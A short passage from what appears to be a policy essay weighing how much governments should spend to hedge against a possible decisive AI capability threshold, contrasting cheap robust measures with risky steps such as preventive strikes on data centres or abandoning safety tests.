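If the chance of a threshold is 11 percent, a government should pay up to 11 percent of the possible loss, and if the chance is 4 percent, up to 4 percent. Repairing known flaws in power and water systems, hiding missile launchers better and testing models before release probably cost much less than either limit, so the exact discount hardly matters for these measures. They would also help against ordinary hackers and missiles, as radar helped against an air force that could not deliver a knockout blow.

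The rule gives a different answer for steps that are dangerous if the forecast is wrong. A state that bombs a rival's data centres because it sees an 11 percent chance of a decisive weapon would start a war needlessly 89 percent of the time. Dropping safety tests to win a race, or replacing proven forces with ones that depend on AI nobody has built yet, is also dangerous if the forecast is wrong. Such steps need a much higher probability than the record supports, and some, like a preventive attack on a nuclear power, might not be worth taking even at 77 percent.
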